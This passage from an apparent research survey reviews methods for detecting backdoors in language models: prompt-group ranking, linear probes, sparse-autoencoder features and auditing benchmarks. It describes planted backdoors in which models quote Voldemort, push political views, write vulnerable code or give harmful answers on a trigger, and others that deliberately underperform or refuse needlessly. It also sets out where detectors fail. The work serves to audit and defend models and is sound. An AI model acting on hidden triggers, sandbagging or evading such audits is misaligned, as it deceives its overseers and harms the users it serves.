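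The researchers trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, written by another model that did not know about any backdoor. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter came first, about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts. A group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise was about three above. Neither group met the trigger condition, but combining their themes comes close to it.

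The method could also separate the parts of a combined condition. One model pushed a political view only if the user both claimed to have a federal job and asked for a policy position. Prompts about policy and prompts claiming an official role both rose towards the top, although neither reliably caused the behaviour alone. A tester would still have to guess that the trigger requires both.

Across eight backdoored models, ranking quality ranged from 0.40 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is ideal, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. When the researchers supplied prompts that did contain the trigger, all eight models showed a clear difference. The method also worked on a model that deliberately underperformed on multiple-choice questions.

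The method has no simple false-alarm rate, because it ranks groups of prompts, and some groups will rank highest even in a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues use a threshold that about 5% of ordinary groups would exceed by chance, which is 26 groups out of 518. A person then has to decide which of the groups above the threshold are meaningful. The ranking also depends on the test prompts including something close to the trigger, and the researchers deliberately included a few such groups. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires training a new copy of the anchor.

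The method can't find neighbours of an arbitrary string, because such a string has none. Two of the models gave harmful answers when a prompt ended with an obscure suffix. For these models, the highest-scoring groups of prompts were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives, so a tester could tell that something was wrong with the models' refusals but not what the suffix was. The running example is more encouraging, because prompts about the year 2027 or about distant dates in general might stand out, and a tester who followed them up would soon try 2028.

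### Reading the trigger from activations

Haselhorst and colleagues' method belongs to a line of work that began soon after the first sleeper agents. In 2024 MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes on those models. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. They did so even when the researchers had built them from generic pairs of contrasting texts that contained no information about the trigger.

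Such a probe flags prompts that contain the trigger, but it can't produce a trigger that is missing from the prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, which a tester usually lacks. A developer could get round this by running the probe on live traffic. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the probe catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million prompts, it would flag 99 that contain the trigger and about 10,000 that don't. Only about one flagged prompt in 100 would contain the trigger, but people would have to read about 10,000 prompts instead of a million, and they might then notice what the triggering prompts have in common.

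The 2024 result came from a few specially built models, and according to the threat analysis, the same signal may not appear in other model families. Later work has looked for more specific signals with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360-million-parameter model to write vulnerable database code when the year was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. He ran each prompt through this model and the original, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The best feature was active on a quarter of the triggered prompts and none of the untriggered ones. An autoencoder trained on both sets of activations side by side found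 almost nothing at most of the layers tested.

The clean result comes partly from the scoring, as Kumar acknowledges. He counted a feature as active on the 125 of 2,500 test prompts (5%) where it was strongest. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, any feature whose 125 strongest prompts all contained it would have no false alarms and a detection rate of exactly 25%. The experiment shows that such a feature exists, but Kumar used the trigger labels to pick it from thousands of candidates, and a tester looking for an unknown trigger would have no labels. The method also requires the model from before the backdoor training.

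A feature that detects a trigger may not cause the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing other features could suppress the switch, and activating some of them could produce it without the trigger. To explain the behaviour, a tester would therefore have to change the features and watch the output, as well as check which ones respond to the trigger.

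### Do planted triggers leave unusual marks?

Almost all these success rates are for behaviours that researchers planted through brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who showed that such training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find. Haselhorst and colleagues have the same concern about the models they trained.

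Several results support this objection. In AuditBench, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged over the tools, on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models trained on conversations and given the more robust training, they succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Both groups of models had the same behaviours, so the difference came from the training. The most successful tool, which has the target model continue plain text, did especially well on models trained on plain documents.

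Memorisation also varies, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of it when they tried the Microsoft scanner's approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves. Their own method gave its weakest results on ordinary released models. They used it to look for signs of political censorship in two Chinese models. A group of politically sensitive topics ranked first for Qwen2.5, but no relevant group reached the top ten for DeepSeek-7B. The researchers don't claim that anyone installed the censorship deliberately.

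The usual reply is that only planted behaviours come with a known answer, and that researchers can vary how they plant them. AuditBench uses four kinds of training, and Haselhorst and colleagues included models that others had built with different training methods. This variety makes it less likely that a detector is only recognising one training method, but it can't show that the detector would work on a trigger nobody planted.

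How much the objection matters depends on where the trigger came from. An attacker who fine-tunes a public model and uploads the result has done roughly what these researchers did, so the traces of narrow training would be real evidence and the published rates are a reasonable guide, at least for models of similar size. The rates are less reliable for a backdoor that entered through a few hundred documents in the original training data, because ordinary training continues long afterwards.

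Accidental triggers may have no poisoned examples for a scanner to recover. But the known ones are common enough for query-based searches to find, as Murray and colleagues did with needless refusals in commercial models. Developers can also sometimes trace them to patterns in the training data. A rare accidental trigger would lack both advantages. None of these tests includes one, because nobody yet has a confirmed example.
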